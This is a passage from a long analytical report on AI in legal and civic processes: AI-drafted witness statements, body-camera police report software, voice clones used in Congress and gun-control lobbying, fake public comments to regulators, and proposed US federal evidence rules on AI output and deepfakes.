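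Expert witnesses could use AI but would have to disclose it when it affected the substance of their reports, in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. Treating experts differently from other witnesses makes sense, because an expert's method, unlike a witness's memory, can be explained and repeated. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in their arguments, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026).

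Focusing on results is sensible in principle, since nobody is harmed when software corrects Lewis's spelling, but the word "influenced" could cover more than drafting. A solicitor might have AI read 5,000 emails and suggest questions for a witness, whose answers then go into the statement. The software would have affected which subjects came up without writing any of the statement. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers fear even routine preparation and research could count. New South Wales avoids much of this difficulty by expressly allowing preparatory work, and an English rule could do the same.

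A witness may also not know whether AI was used. If a solicitor used software to polish the interview notes, the witness sees only the tidy draft and can sign a false declaration without knowing it is false. Under the February version, the question at least went to the person who had probably used the tool.

None of this is binding yet, because the Civil Procedure Rule Committee still has to write the new practice direction. As of early December 2026, witnesses in English civil cases don't have to declare anything about AI, but the existing requirement to use their own words still applies.

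Partway through a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court, it emerged that the complainant had used AI to prepare for giving oral evidence. The complainant's phone held an account of the night, followed by practice cross-examination questions with suggested answers. The trial judge treated this as coaching and stopped the case, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2026 and ordered the trial to go ahead.

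The complainant had recorded a police interview long before using AI, so the jury had an uncontaminated account for comparison. The court also observed that witness coaching normally happens in private, whereas a jury could see this material "in its entirety". It still said that all witnesses should be firmly discouraged from preparing this way.

### Language, disability and cost

Strict rules on AI drafting most affect people who can't easily write a statement themselves, such as those who don't speak the court's language well or who have dyslexia or a brain injury. Many of them can't pay a lawyer to write it.

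Both sets of rules make some allowance for translation. The Land and Environment Court's note exempts software that only translates. The Civil Justice Council's February paper suggested letting parties file a publicly available machine translation if they name the tool, because the other side would have the original and could check it. This is a good arrangement. Khan's brother, for instance, could have filed his letter in his own language beside the English version, and any enthusiasm about driveways added in translation would have been easy to trace.

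The council counted accessibility software and transcription as "administrative uses" that need no declaration. That covers someone who dictates a statement because they can't type, but it doesn't clearly cover someone with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, who types a few key words and picks from sentences that a model suggests. Those sentences are new content, but they may be the closest that person can get to their own words. A court could accept them if the witness confirmed each one and kept the key words they had typed.

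Cost affects the most people. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, that people filed this year in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties. Signs of AI use are not proof of it, as the *Khan* reference showed, and a lawsuit contains argument as well as evidence. But people who draft their lawsuits with a chatbot will presumably also use it for their witness statements.

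The Civil Justice Council called it inevitable that litigants without lawyers would use chatbots, and was reluctant to discourage them because a chatbot may be the only help they get. Its final report left these litigants for separate and urgent work. New South Wales applies its ban on AI-drafted affidavits to them as well, so a party who can't afford a solicitor to improve the wording of an affidavit may not use a free program instead.

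The usual justification for treating solicitors' drafting differently from a language model's is that only solicitors have professional duties. This has some merit, but solicitors also embellish. In *JD Wetherspoon v Harris* (2013), an English judge found witness statements full of argument and commentary to be an abuse.

England's business courts already have a standard that would suit both. A lawyer may take the main responsibility for drafting a trial statement, but the content must come from the record of the interview and not go beyond it. Lewis's draft breaks that rule in seven places, though a version with only the grammar corrected would comply. The council worried that AI-assisted statements could mislead because nobody has to keep those interview records, which is a good reason to require people to keep them.

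### How police reports come from body-camera audio

Companies now sell software that writes official statements, and police reports are the largest category. Prosecutors rely on these reports when deciding whether to bring charges, and many defendants plead guilty before the officer who signed the report has answered any questions about it.

Axon, the leading American maker of police body cameras, launched a tool called Draft One in 2024. Software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative in the officer's voice, leaving marked gaps where the officer must add detail. The officer edits the draft, fills the gaps, confirms that it is accurate and moves the text into the department's records system. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the same sequence.

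An officer who uses it this way has a much better starting point than Lewis, because the draft comes from a recording made at the time. But the audio doesn't capture silent actions, such as a man nodding, backing away or reaching into his jacket. If the officer shouts "stop resisting", the transcript includes those words whether or not anyone was resisting.

Mistakes in AI-written police reports can be hard to notice. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police not to submit such reports. The office described one that was excellent except that it mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer reading quickly could easily miss a colleague's name, and the defence would use the mistake to attack the entire report.

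Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union raised a different objection in 2024. An officer's memory and the camera's recording are separate evidence, and a court learns something from comparing them. If software drafts the report from the recording, the two will agree simply because one came from the other. Lewis's word "intoxicated" presents the same problem. Having the officer dictate a short account before seeing any draft would largely solve it, but would take up some of the time the tool is meant to save.

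### Whether the software saves time

The main argument for these tools is that they save officers time on paperwork, which takes up much of their shifts. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim in a randomised trial in the patrol division of a medium-sized American police department. The trial compared 755 reports by 85 officers, some written with AI assistance and some without, and found no significant difference in how long the reports took. A wider comparison of 6,084 reports over a year had the same result.

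The trial covered one department and an early version of the software. Newer models probably write better drafts, but that may not help much, because the officer still has to supply what the audio missed and check the draft just as carefully, however fluent it is. A department that reports large time savings should find out whether its officers are still reading the drafts. The trial measured time, not accuracy, so it can't show whether AI-assisted reports contain more errors than ordinary reports, which contain many.

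### California's disclosure law

Draft One as first sold made it hard for outsiders to study those errors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that the technology was "deliberately built to obscure" which parts of a finished report AI had written. A defence lawyer would regard the original draft as evidence, but in a recorded discussion that EFF obtained, an Axon product manager said that the company did not store it, by design, to spare its customers "disclosure headaches".

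California responded with SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls it the first state law to require such disclosure, although EFF had already cited Utah as passing laws on these tools.

California's SB 524 requires police agencies to have a policy on AI-assisted reports, according to LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). Each report must name every AI program used and state prominently that it was written "either fully or in part using artificial intelligence". The officer must also sign the report to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

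Readers learn very little from the notice alone, because "fully or in part" covers both a report in which AI corrected a comma and one the officer barely looked at. Agencies must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, which is more useful because anyone can then compare the two and see what the officer changed. EFF gave this as a main reason for supporting the bill. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, agencies must also keep an audit trail showing who used the software and which footage it drew on.

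Kate Chatfield, who heads the California Public Defenders Association, supported the law on due process grounds, saying in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth". A public defender who has the footage, the draft and the final report can trace a doubtful sentence to the recording, the model or the officer, but this takes hours, and public defenders have little time to spare.

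The law also provides that the AI draft is not the officer's statement. If the draft included a line about a suspect raising his hands and the officer deleted it, the defence presumably can't present the draft as the officer's earlier, contradictory account. It can still ask the officer why he or she deleted the line.

### An immigration agent's use of ChatGPT

State rules of this kind don't govern federal agents. In November 2025, Judge Sara Ellis of the federal district court in Chicago issued a 223-page opinion on immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists. She compared the agents' written reports with body-camera footage and repeatedly found that they didn't match.

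In a footnote, Ellis described footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to compile a narrative for a report. The agent had given it a brief sentence about the encounter and several images. She wrote that using ChatGPT for reports on the use of force "further undermines their credibility" and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

The footnote establishes only one instance of an agent using ChatGPT to write a report. Ellis suggested that ChatGPT might explain the other inaccuracies, but agents have long written self-serving reports without software. An appeals court had paused her order restricting the agents' tactics, which it thought too broad, but the pause was unrelated to the footnote.

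Even this single instance is serious. Draft One begins with a transcript of the whole encounter, but this agent gave the program almost nothing, so the model had to supply most of any full narrative. American courts judge force largely by what a reasonable officer would have perceived at that moment, and photographs can't show what this agent saw or feared. Ian Adams, who led the trial on report-writing time, called the episode a "nightmare scenario" in an interview with the Associated Press. It came to light because the agent's body camera was running while he typed.

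## Cloned voices and AI-written comments before legislatures and agencies

Legislatures and agencies often have only a name or a voice to identify the people who write or call, and they seldom question them, whereas an officer who signs a police report can be questioned about it later. One member of Congress used a clone of her own voice to keep working, and bereaved families used voice clones to lobby for gun control. Advocacy campaigns have also sent regulators comments under the names of residents who say they never wrote them.

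### Jennifer Wexton's voice

Jennifer Wexton, a Virginia Democrat, learned in 2023 that she had progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that took away much of her speech and movement. By May 2024 she was addressing the House of Representatives through a text-to-speech app with a robotic voice. The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs saw a video of this and contacted her office. Wexton approved, and her staff spent a couple of weeks compiling more than an hour of recordings from before the illness affected her voice, according to Washington Post excerpts published by Brain Support Network. The company then built the clone in a few days.

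Wexton types what she wants to say, rearranges the text with a stylus and presses play, according to the Associated Press story *A neurological disorder stole her voice. Jennifer Wexton takes it back*, published by ABC News. The process is slow, so the AP sent her some questions before the interview. Because she types and plays the text herself, she approves every statement as she makes it.

On 25 July 2024, Representative Jennifer Wexton used an AI clone of her voice to give a speech about disability rights, believed to be the first on the House floor in a cloned voice. She told members that an AI re-creation of her voice "does the public speaking for me now". The Congressional Record's *Disability Rights* (2024) prints the speech under her name, like any other member's. Politicians often read speeches that their staff drafted, so it would hardly matter if an aide had helped with this one.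 She was in the chamber and chose to play the speech, and anyone who doubted that she meant it could ask her.

Her colleague Don Beyer called the result "a good deepfake" but immediately added that it was not really a fake, according to Michigan Public's *A neurological disease stole Rep. Jennifer Wexton's voice* (2024). He was right to correct himself, because the speech was openly synthetic and the words were hers.

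The clone's tone was less faithful because the recordings came from speeches and public events. Wexton found that it made everything sound "like some big proclamation", and her sons disliked it for that reason. This tone does no harm in a speech to the House, but it could mislead jurors judging a witness.

Anyone who could log in to Wexton's voice clone could make her appear to say anything, so she limited access to three people. The risk is greater for a politician than for most patients, because a short clip in a familiar voice can spread long before she types a denial.

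### The Shotline

On 14 February 2024, six years after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, two gun control groups launched the Shotline. The website sent members of Congress phone calls in the cloned voices of six people who had died by gunfire. Manuel and Patricia Oliver, whose son Joaquin died at Parkland, run one of the groups, Change the Ref. The other, March For Our Lives, grew out of the same shooting. Visitors listened to the messages, entered a zip code and sent a call. They had sent more than 54,000 calls within about a week, according to a CNN report published by KSL, *These 6 young people died by gun violence*.

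Each family consented, according to Michigan Public's *Gun violence killed them. Now, their voices will lobby Congress* (2024). Brett Cross spent hours going through playground videos for clear audio of Uzi Garcia, a 10-year-old who died in the Uvalde school shooting, and listened to the clone over and over before approving it. Cross was Uzi's uncle (Fortune, 2024), though CNN called him the boy's father. The groups invited other families to submit voices and promised to check identities and approvals first. Manuel Oliver said some bereaved parents were reluctant to take part.

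None of the six people had agreed to this. Three of them were adults when they died, aged 20, 23 and 30, so the consent given for them can't have rested on a parent's ordinary authority over a minor child. Irene Solaiman, who led policy work at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that nobody has settled which loved ones should control such a voice. The law on replicas of the dead only partly settles the question.

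The advertising agency MullenLowe wrote the scripts with each family and tried to match how the person would have talked, according to Muse by Clios' *This Powerhouse Gun-Safety Appeal Uses AI to Recreate Victims' Voices*. The software needed only six seconds of reference audio, though the makers used more. One script, reproduced by Love the Work, quotes a lyric that the musician Akilah Dasilva wrote about throwing all the guns "in a trash bag". The lyric gave his family some evidence of what he thought about guns, but nobody can know what a 10-year-old would have thought about firearms legislation.

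That gap matters less here than it did in the Pelkey case. Most of each script describes a shooting, which a congressional office can look up, and demands new laws. A legislator who finds the voice manipulative can ignore it, and a legislator who is moved by it won't lengthen anyone's prison sentence as a result.

The calls disclosed the use of AI, but late. March For Our Lives' *Voices lost to gun violence return to call lawmakers* gives the text of Joaquin's message, which opens with "Hello, I'm Joaquin Oliver" and explains only after about 75 words, roughly half a minute of speech, that his parents used AI to re-create his voice. One expert told CNN that the calls were clear "up front", which is too generous. A Capitol Hill intern who answered one wrote in Glimpse from the Globe's *AI is Resurrecting School Shooting Victims in Calls to Congress* that something about the child's voice seemed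 off but was impossible to pinpoint.

Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, considered the project acceptable because the organisers disclosed the AI and weren't trying to deceive anyone. He was right about their intentions, but an opening line such as "This is an AI voice, and Joaquin's parents approved these words" would have been fairer to whoever answered the phone. It would also have lessened the shock that Manuel Oliver wanted. He said that people's discomfort was the point.

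The scripts also did not identify the person who sent the call. Congressional offices log calls partly to learn what their own constituents think, but from a message attributed to Uzi Garcia they could learn only that someone had entered a zip code. One person could send many calls, so the 54,000 calls may have come from fewer than 54,000 people.

The Olivers went further in August 2025, when the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an AI rendering of Joaquin, according to Axios' *Parents of Parkland shooting victim use AI to "bring him back"* (2025). A family can approve a recorded message line by line, as Cross did, but it can't do that for answers that software generates during a conversation.

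### False comments to the FCC in 2017

Campaigns were attributing statements to people who never made them on a large scale before they had language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal *net neutrality*, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

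About 8.5 million of the fakes came from a campaign broadband companies funded to show support for repeal. The campaign hired marketing firms to sign people up, typically by offering gift cards or entry in a prize draw. Most of these firms instead invented the sign-ups, using names and addresses they already held, so real people appeared to favour a policy they might never have heard of. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used software to file more than 7.7 million comments under made-up names in support of net neutrality.

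Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) reports that telecom giants hired firms to flood the FCC with comments from fake and dead people. The New York Attorney General's investigators said that the broadband group had ignored warning signs, but they did not find that it knew about the fabrication. Still, paying contractors for a set number of supporters gives them an obvious reason to invent some.

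The student's comments inflated the total without impersonating any particular person. The marketing firms' comments did more harm because they also falsely attributed opinions to real people, and anyone could find those opinions by searching for the people's names.

### The emails to Southern California's air regulator

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set targets for selling electric ones. The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Agency insiders say an agenda item usually draws a handful of comments at most.

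A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, reported that public affairs consultant Matt Klink had run the campaign through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. He did not tell the newspaper who had paid for the campaign.

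Staff became suspicious partly because one email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages also came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. Neither detail proves much, because advocacy platforms routinely send mail on behalf of the people who sign up, and the thanks to Nastri could have come from a badly filled template.

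The agency then contacted 172 of the people named on the emails and asked whether they had sent a comment or authorised anyone to send one for them. Of the five who replied, two said they had and three said they knew nothing about it.

Those three answers are good evidence that some of the comments were false, but five replies are too few to tell how many. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample of everyone named, three denials would be consistent with a true share of false comments anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't, because someone who has just discovered a forged letter has more reason to reply than someone who remembers clicking a button, and many people delete unexpected emails that ask them to confirm something. To estimate the share to within about ten percentage points, the agency would have needed around 100 replies, which would have meant contacting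 roughly 3,400 people at the same response rate. The agency said it couldn't draw a definitive conclusion.

A coalition of California cities and counties later described the result less carefully, telling legislators that "many" people had denied knowledge of the emails.

Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools that personalise messages. He had earlier told a trade magazine that the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, about 4% of them sent a message, which is plausible when sending one takes a click or two. Klink said the campaign had made it easy for residents to voice their concerns. Neither statement explains the three denials. CiviClick's records of who clicked and when might explain them, and an investigator could demand those records.

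The label *AI-generated* in the republished headline is therefore unproven, and the article itself acknowledges that nobody knows how the campaign used AI. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate. That spring, Takemura found that no formal investigation had begun.

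It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. The board voted 7–5 against the rules and sent them back for further work. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, and Klink boasted that they had helped change the outcome. But members had other reasons to vote no. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost.

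Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the comments the Bay Area's air regulator received under their names. The comments came from a campaign run through another platform, Speak4. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails about a gas pipeline sent under constituents' names, and the constituents had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. In October 2026, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, wrote that a "substantial share" of the comments on a data centre's air permit raised concerns (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns*). One Albuquerque resident filed a comment to say that earlier ones in her name, supporting the project, were not hers.

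### Argument and numbers

A comment's legal weight in federal rulemaking depends mainly on its content. Agencies must consider the relevant points raised in comments and answer the significant ones, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. Agencies do not have to side with the majority. If a comment shows that an agency has underestimated the cost of rewiring old houses, the agency must respond to that point, whoever wrote the comment.

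Many comments also describe the sender's circumstances. "I'm retired and can't afford a new heater" is evidence about the rule's effects only if such a person exists and said so. Language models worsen this problem because they can invent a different hardship for every letter. Officials have long discounted thousands of identical form letters as the work of one organiser, while accepting that real people signed them. Rewording each letter with software hides their common origin. A resident who agreed to oppose the fees may then end up describing a broken furnace she doesn't own, much as Lewis, the hypothetical crash witness, swore to headlights he never noticed.

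Elected officials also care about numbers, with good reason. Some members of the South Coast board hold elected office, and part of their job is to know whether voters will tolerate a fee. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, argues in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that comments used to provide this information because writing one took some effort. He asks how a mayor can tell what matters to people if AI reduces that effort to nothing.

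A comment total can be badly wrong even without false names. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a flaw in the federal government's main comment site. Anyone who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public count. When Marcum and Haddad tried this on one set of proposals, the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules, but the real figure was a little over 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question about how many people a file represented on 4 September 2026 and relabelled the count six days later.

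An agency that wants to measure public opinion would do better to survey randomly chosen residents. Even genuine comments come only from people who heard about the proposal and cared enough to write, so they overstate the strength of feeling on whichever side organised better.

### How agencies check who is commenting

Federal law does not require agencies to verify commenters' identities, and the main federal site accepts anonymous comments. State and local practice varies. Agencies have mostly tightened their checks after a scandal. For example, the New Mexico Environment Department changed its comment portal in August 2026 after reports of fraud (KSFR, *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports*, 2026). South Coast has considered a secure portal and having a person check every submission.

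These measures establish different things. A puzzle that blocks bots suggests that a person submitted the comment, but that person may have used someone else's name. Asking for a zip code, which Planning Magazine's experts favour because it requires little of commenters, filters out only outsiders who don't think to enter a local one. If the agency emails a confirmation link to the address given with the comment, a click shows that someone with access to that inbox approved it. This would probably have caught the South Coast letters that the three residents disowned, unless the sender had also made up their email addresses. Checking identity documents would be stronger still, but it would deter people who fear their employer or the immigration authorities, and the agency would have to protect the documents.

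The confirmation link seems the best default for any comment that an agency intends to count. An honest commenter only has to click once, and the agency doesn't have to guess which comments a machine wrote. The message containing the link should include the comment's full text, so that people approve the words and not just the use of their names. Agencies could still read unconfirmed comments for their arguments, which would protect anyone who wants to stay anonymous.

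Agencies also need a way to correct the record. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended letting people report comments falsely filed under their names and ask to have them anonymised or taken offline. This helps only people who find out about the comments, and few residents search an air permit file for their own names.

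California's SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, forbids anyone to knowingly use AI "to falsely represent that a natural person" contacted or appeared before a government agency. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the text. The new section names no penalty and covers only false comments that involve AI. A firm that copied names from a marketing list into an ordinary template, as contractors did in the FCC proceeding, could therefore argue that the ban doesn't apply to it, though other laws on fraud or impersonation might.

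The same law lets agencies use certain verification tools to check for AI. An earlier California law requires large AI developers to offer these tools, which are meant to detect audio, images and video made by their systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). The tools may help identify a synthetic speaker at an online hearing, but they are not designed for text, which is what South Coast received.

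Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they feared that officials would have to interrogate commenters to find out who had used AI, or could dismiss an inconvenient person as a machine. The worry is practical because California's open meetings law lets people speak under an alias. Legislators responded by protecting people who use AI for their own participation, including through assistive technology, as long as they don't comment far more often than a person ordinarily would. A resident who has lost her speech can therefore address her city council through a clone of her own voice, as Wexton addressed the House.

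## The proposed federal evidence rules on machine-generated material and deepfakes

Changing the Federal Rules of Evidence takes years. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a small panel of judges and lawyers, drafts a proposal, and a senior panel called the Standing Committee decides whether to publish it for comment. The final text must then get through the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, then the Supreme Court and Congress. Minutes from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) record that its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, warned in May 2026 that a deepfake rule could not take effect before December 2028 even if the judiciary published it that summer.

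The committee began studying AI in 2023 and agreed in November 2024 to draft two rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024). Proposed Rule 707 covers output that everyone agrees came from a machine, such as a facial recognition match. Draft Rule 901(c) covers items that one side suspects are deepfakes. Grossman and Grimm (2025) make a similar distinction in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*. An openly synthetic replica counts as acknowledged AI, but the committee has mostly considered software that analyses things rather than software that impersonates people.

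### Two standards of proof

Both drafts depend on how sure a judge must be before a jury sees an item. For authentication, the judge needs only *evidence sufficient to support a finding*, which means that a reasonable jury could conclude the item is probably genuine. The Supreme Court described this test in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988). For most other admissibility questions, the judge must personally find that the necessary fact is more likely true than not. The Court adopted this standard, called *preponderance of the evidence*, for these questions in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987).

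Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a recording is genuine, but a witness has sworn that she recognises the voice and a reasonable juror might believe her. The jury would hear the recording under the sufficiency standard but not under the preponderance standard.

Courts have often let juries decide questions of admissibility that belong to the judge. In 2023 the judiciary wrote the preponderance standard into Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses, because many judges had been leaving an expert's reliability to the jury. In May 2026 the committee voted unanimously to seek comment on adding the same standard to Rule 104(a), the general rule for deciding whether evidence is admissible.

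### How Rule 707 would work

Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony will probably pass four tests:

- it will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- it rests on enough facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- it applies those principles and methods reliably to the case.

Experts who rely on AI already have to pass similar tests. The May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) cites *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute. An expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check his damages figure but couldn't recall what he had typed or explain how Copilot reached its answer. The court ran one prompt through Copilot repeatedly, got a different figure each time, and rejected the expert's calculations.

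Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply if nobody calls an expert. A police employee can run a photograph through a facial recognition system and testify to the result without knowing how the system works. Rule 707 would close that gap. The original text, as quoted by Law360, covered machine-generated evidence offered without an expert that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". A court could admit such evidence only if it passed Rule 702's four tests.

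The proposed rule made an exception for the output of simple scientific instruments. Thermometers presumably qualify, since a hearing on how they work would be unnecessary. But the proposal didn't clearly define which instruments qualified, and commenters complained about this.

### From publication to the decision to wait

In its May 2025 *Report to the Standing Committee*, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended publishing Rule 707 for public comment. The Standing Committee agreed in June, and the comment period opened in August. Nobody had commented by the advisory committee's online meeting on 5 November, but comments arrived over the winter. Hearings were scheduled for 15 and 29 January 2026, and the deadline for comments was 16 February.

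The committee counted 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The agenda book gives a total of more than 70, which may include late comments.

Some critics thought Rule 707 was premature. One witness at the first hearing had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert, according to the testimony packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department called the problem anticipatory. She said that trial judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how lawyers present evidence, and that the department would prefer to have no Rule 707.

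Nicole Owens, Idaho's federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing this evidence. She said that copying a phone with Cellebrite, a tool police use, may not need an expert, but using its AI to find patterns in the messages or infer who knows whom is expert work. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also said the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

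Both sides have an interest, since prosecutors offer much of this evidence and defenders have to fight it. The defenders are more convincing on timing. The case search covered only *generative* AI, whereas Rule 707 would also cover facial recognition and similar tools. The search would also miss cases where a defence lawyer didn't realise that a technician's printout was open to challenge, because without an objection there would be no ruling to find.

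Other critics thought the rule would make matters worse. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, objected in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the text would "open the door to more unreliable testimony, not less". A lawyer who read the rule might conclude that a machine can replace an expert as long as the paperwork is good. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor whose suggestions influenced the draft, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

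Roth is right about the existing law, but a rule that explains how to do something can still encourage people to do it. The committee responded to this concern by considering three new versions in May. One would have required an expert to establish reliability, and another would also have required an expert at trial whom the opponent could cross-examine. Members preferred the third, under which a party must ordinarily provide an expert, but a judge may "in exceptional circumstances" accept other proof, such as independent tests showing a low error rate.

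Most commenters also thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could include emails and faxes. The revised draft refers to *artificial intelligence* and uses wording from a 2020 statute to define it as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people. It drops the exception for simple instruments and instead exempts facts that a court can accept without proof, such as a distance from Google Maps. Shapiro objected that judges would disagree about which technologies qualified. Roth had suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions", which seems better than either label because it describes what makes the evidence risky and doesn't require a definition of AI.

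Some commenters wanted tests designed for AI instead of ones borrowed from Rule 702. The committee's reporter and chief drafter, the Fordham law professor Daniel Capra, rejected this because the same software would then be held to one standard when an expert relied on it and another when no expert did. He copied Rule 702's four tests into Rule 707 so that readers wouldn't have to look them up.

The revised draft also allows the evidence in only if the other side has been given notice. Its explanatory note tells judges to ask whether the training data suits the people in the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opponent has received enough information to challenge it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, though good validation studies can justify admitting it.

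These changes were large enough to need another round of comment. On 7 May the committee voted unanimously to discuss the new version with technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn before publishing anything. The Standing Committee received that plan as an information item for its meeting on 3 and 4 June and had no proposal on Rule 707 to vote on.

### The two steps of Rule 901(c)

The deepfake draft has never been released for comment. In 2025 the committee decided to keep it ready in case courts needed it quickly, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*.

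An opponent who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item would first have to offer "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication"; calling the item a deepfake would not be enough. This sufficiency standard usually applies to the party offering the evidence. If the opponent met it, the proponent would have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The opponent would normally have to give notice before trial, and could still challenge the item before the jury after losing before the judge.

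The higher standard would make the most difference when a witness recognises a voice or face, which is usually enough today. Under the draft note, that testimony ordinarily wouldn't be enough after a credible challenge, because a good fake can fool an honest witness. Capra told the committee about a federal court in Virginia that had admitted a video on a witness's testimony despite a credible deepfake challenge. A New York appeals court had excluded a video, and a dissenting judge complained that proponents would now have to disprove fabrication every time. Capra said the draft would change both results.

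Committee members disagreed about whether AI justifies a special rule. One pointed out that judges have long dealt with hard-to-detect forgeries, and another said that offering a deepfake as evidence is already a crime. Furman thought AI fakes were different because they are easy to make, hard to detect and powerful in front of a jury. He wondered whether a rule could cover every kind of forgery, which would avoid defining generative AI. Capra was reluctant because that would unsettle established law, for example on social media posts.

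Furman's suggestion deserves more attention than it got. Someone who hears his own voice on a recording he never made knows it is false, but not whether the culprit used a voice clone or hired a mimic. The draft applies the higher standard only if he can point to generative AI.

Shapiro asked how anyone could make the initial showing if deepfakes are undetectable. Furman had the opposite worry, that a defendant might make it just by swearing that he isn't the person in the video. Capra answered that the judge would still have to find the denial sufficient, and that circumstances such as the device a file came from could also support a challenge. By September he had proposed adding to the note a list of such circumstances, few of which require anyone to spot a fake by eye. Brinsa reports that the list includes odd metadata, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the file,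 and independent evidence that contradicts the file.

The list helps, but it doesn't settle whether a sworn denial alone is enough to get a hearing. If it is, many defendants could force one, although they would risk a perjury charge. If it isn't, an innocent person may need a forensic expert to get one. A sensible compromise would be to accept a detailed denial together with one piece of supporting evidence, such as a phone bill.

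Shapiro also doubted that judges would enforce the notice requirement against criminal defendants, who could then claim mid-trial that evidence was a deepfake and leave prosecutors having to find an expert. One member imagined the reverse, in which a defendant surprises prosecutors with a fake video of a cooperating witness. Capra replied that the draft would give the government more protection in that situation than it has now.

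Some outside experts had already criticised the committee for being too cautious, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor at Loyola in Los Angeles, has proposed going further than the draft by having only the judge decide whether evidence is authentic. That would stop lawyers from encouraging jurors to distrust everything, but it would leave a defendant no way to persuade the jury that the judge had been fooled.

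### The survey of federal judges

The committee based its decision to wait partly on a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. In January 2026 the centre sent the survey to every federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge and to judges on two specialised courts, and 931 of them (45%) responded. Only 15 of those who responded had handled a case in which one side called an image or a recording a deepfake, and most of the 15 had seen this just once.

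That is 1.6% of those who replied. A judge who has handled a deepfake dispute probably has more reason to answer a questionnaire about deepfakes, so the rate among all judges may be lower. If none of the judges who did not reply had seen a challenge, the rate would be about 0.7%.

Those figures count challenges, so they include any mistaken ones and leave out deepfakes that nobody questioned. The survey did not cover state courts, which hear most divorces and custody disputes. According to Brinsa, a Virginia judge told Law.com that family cases had become a hotbed for fabricated images.

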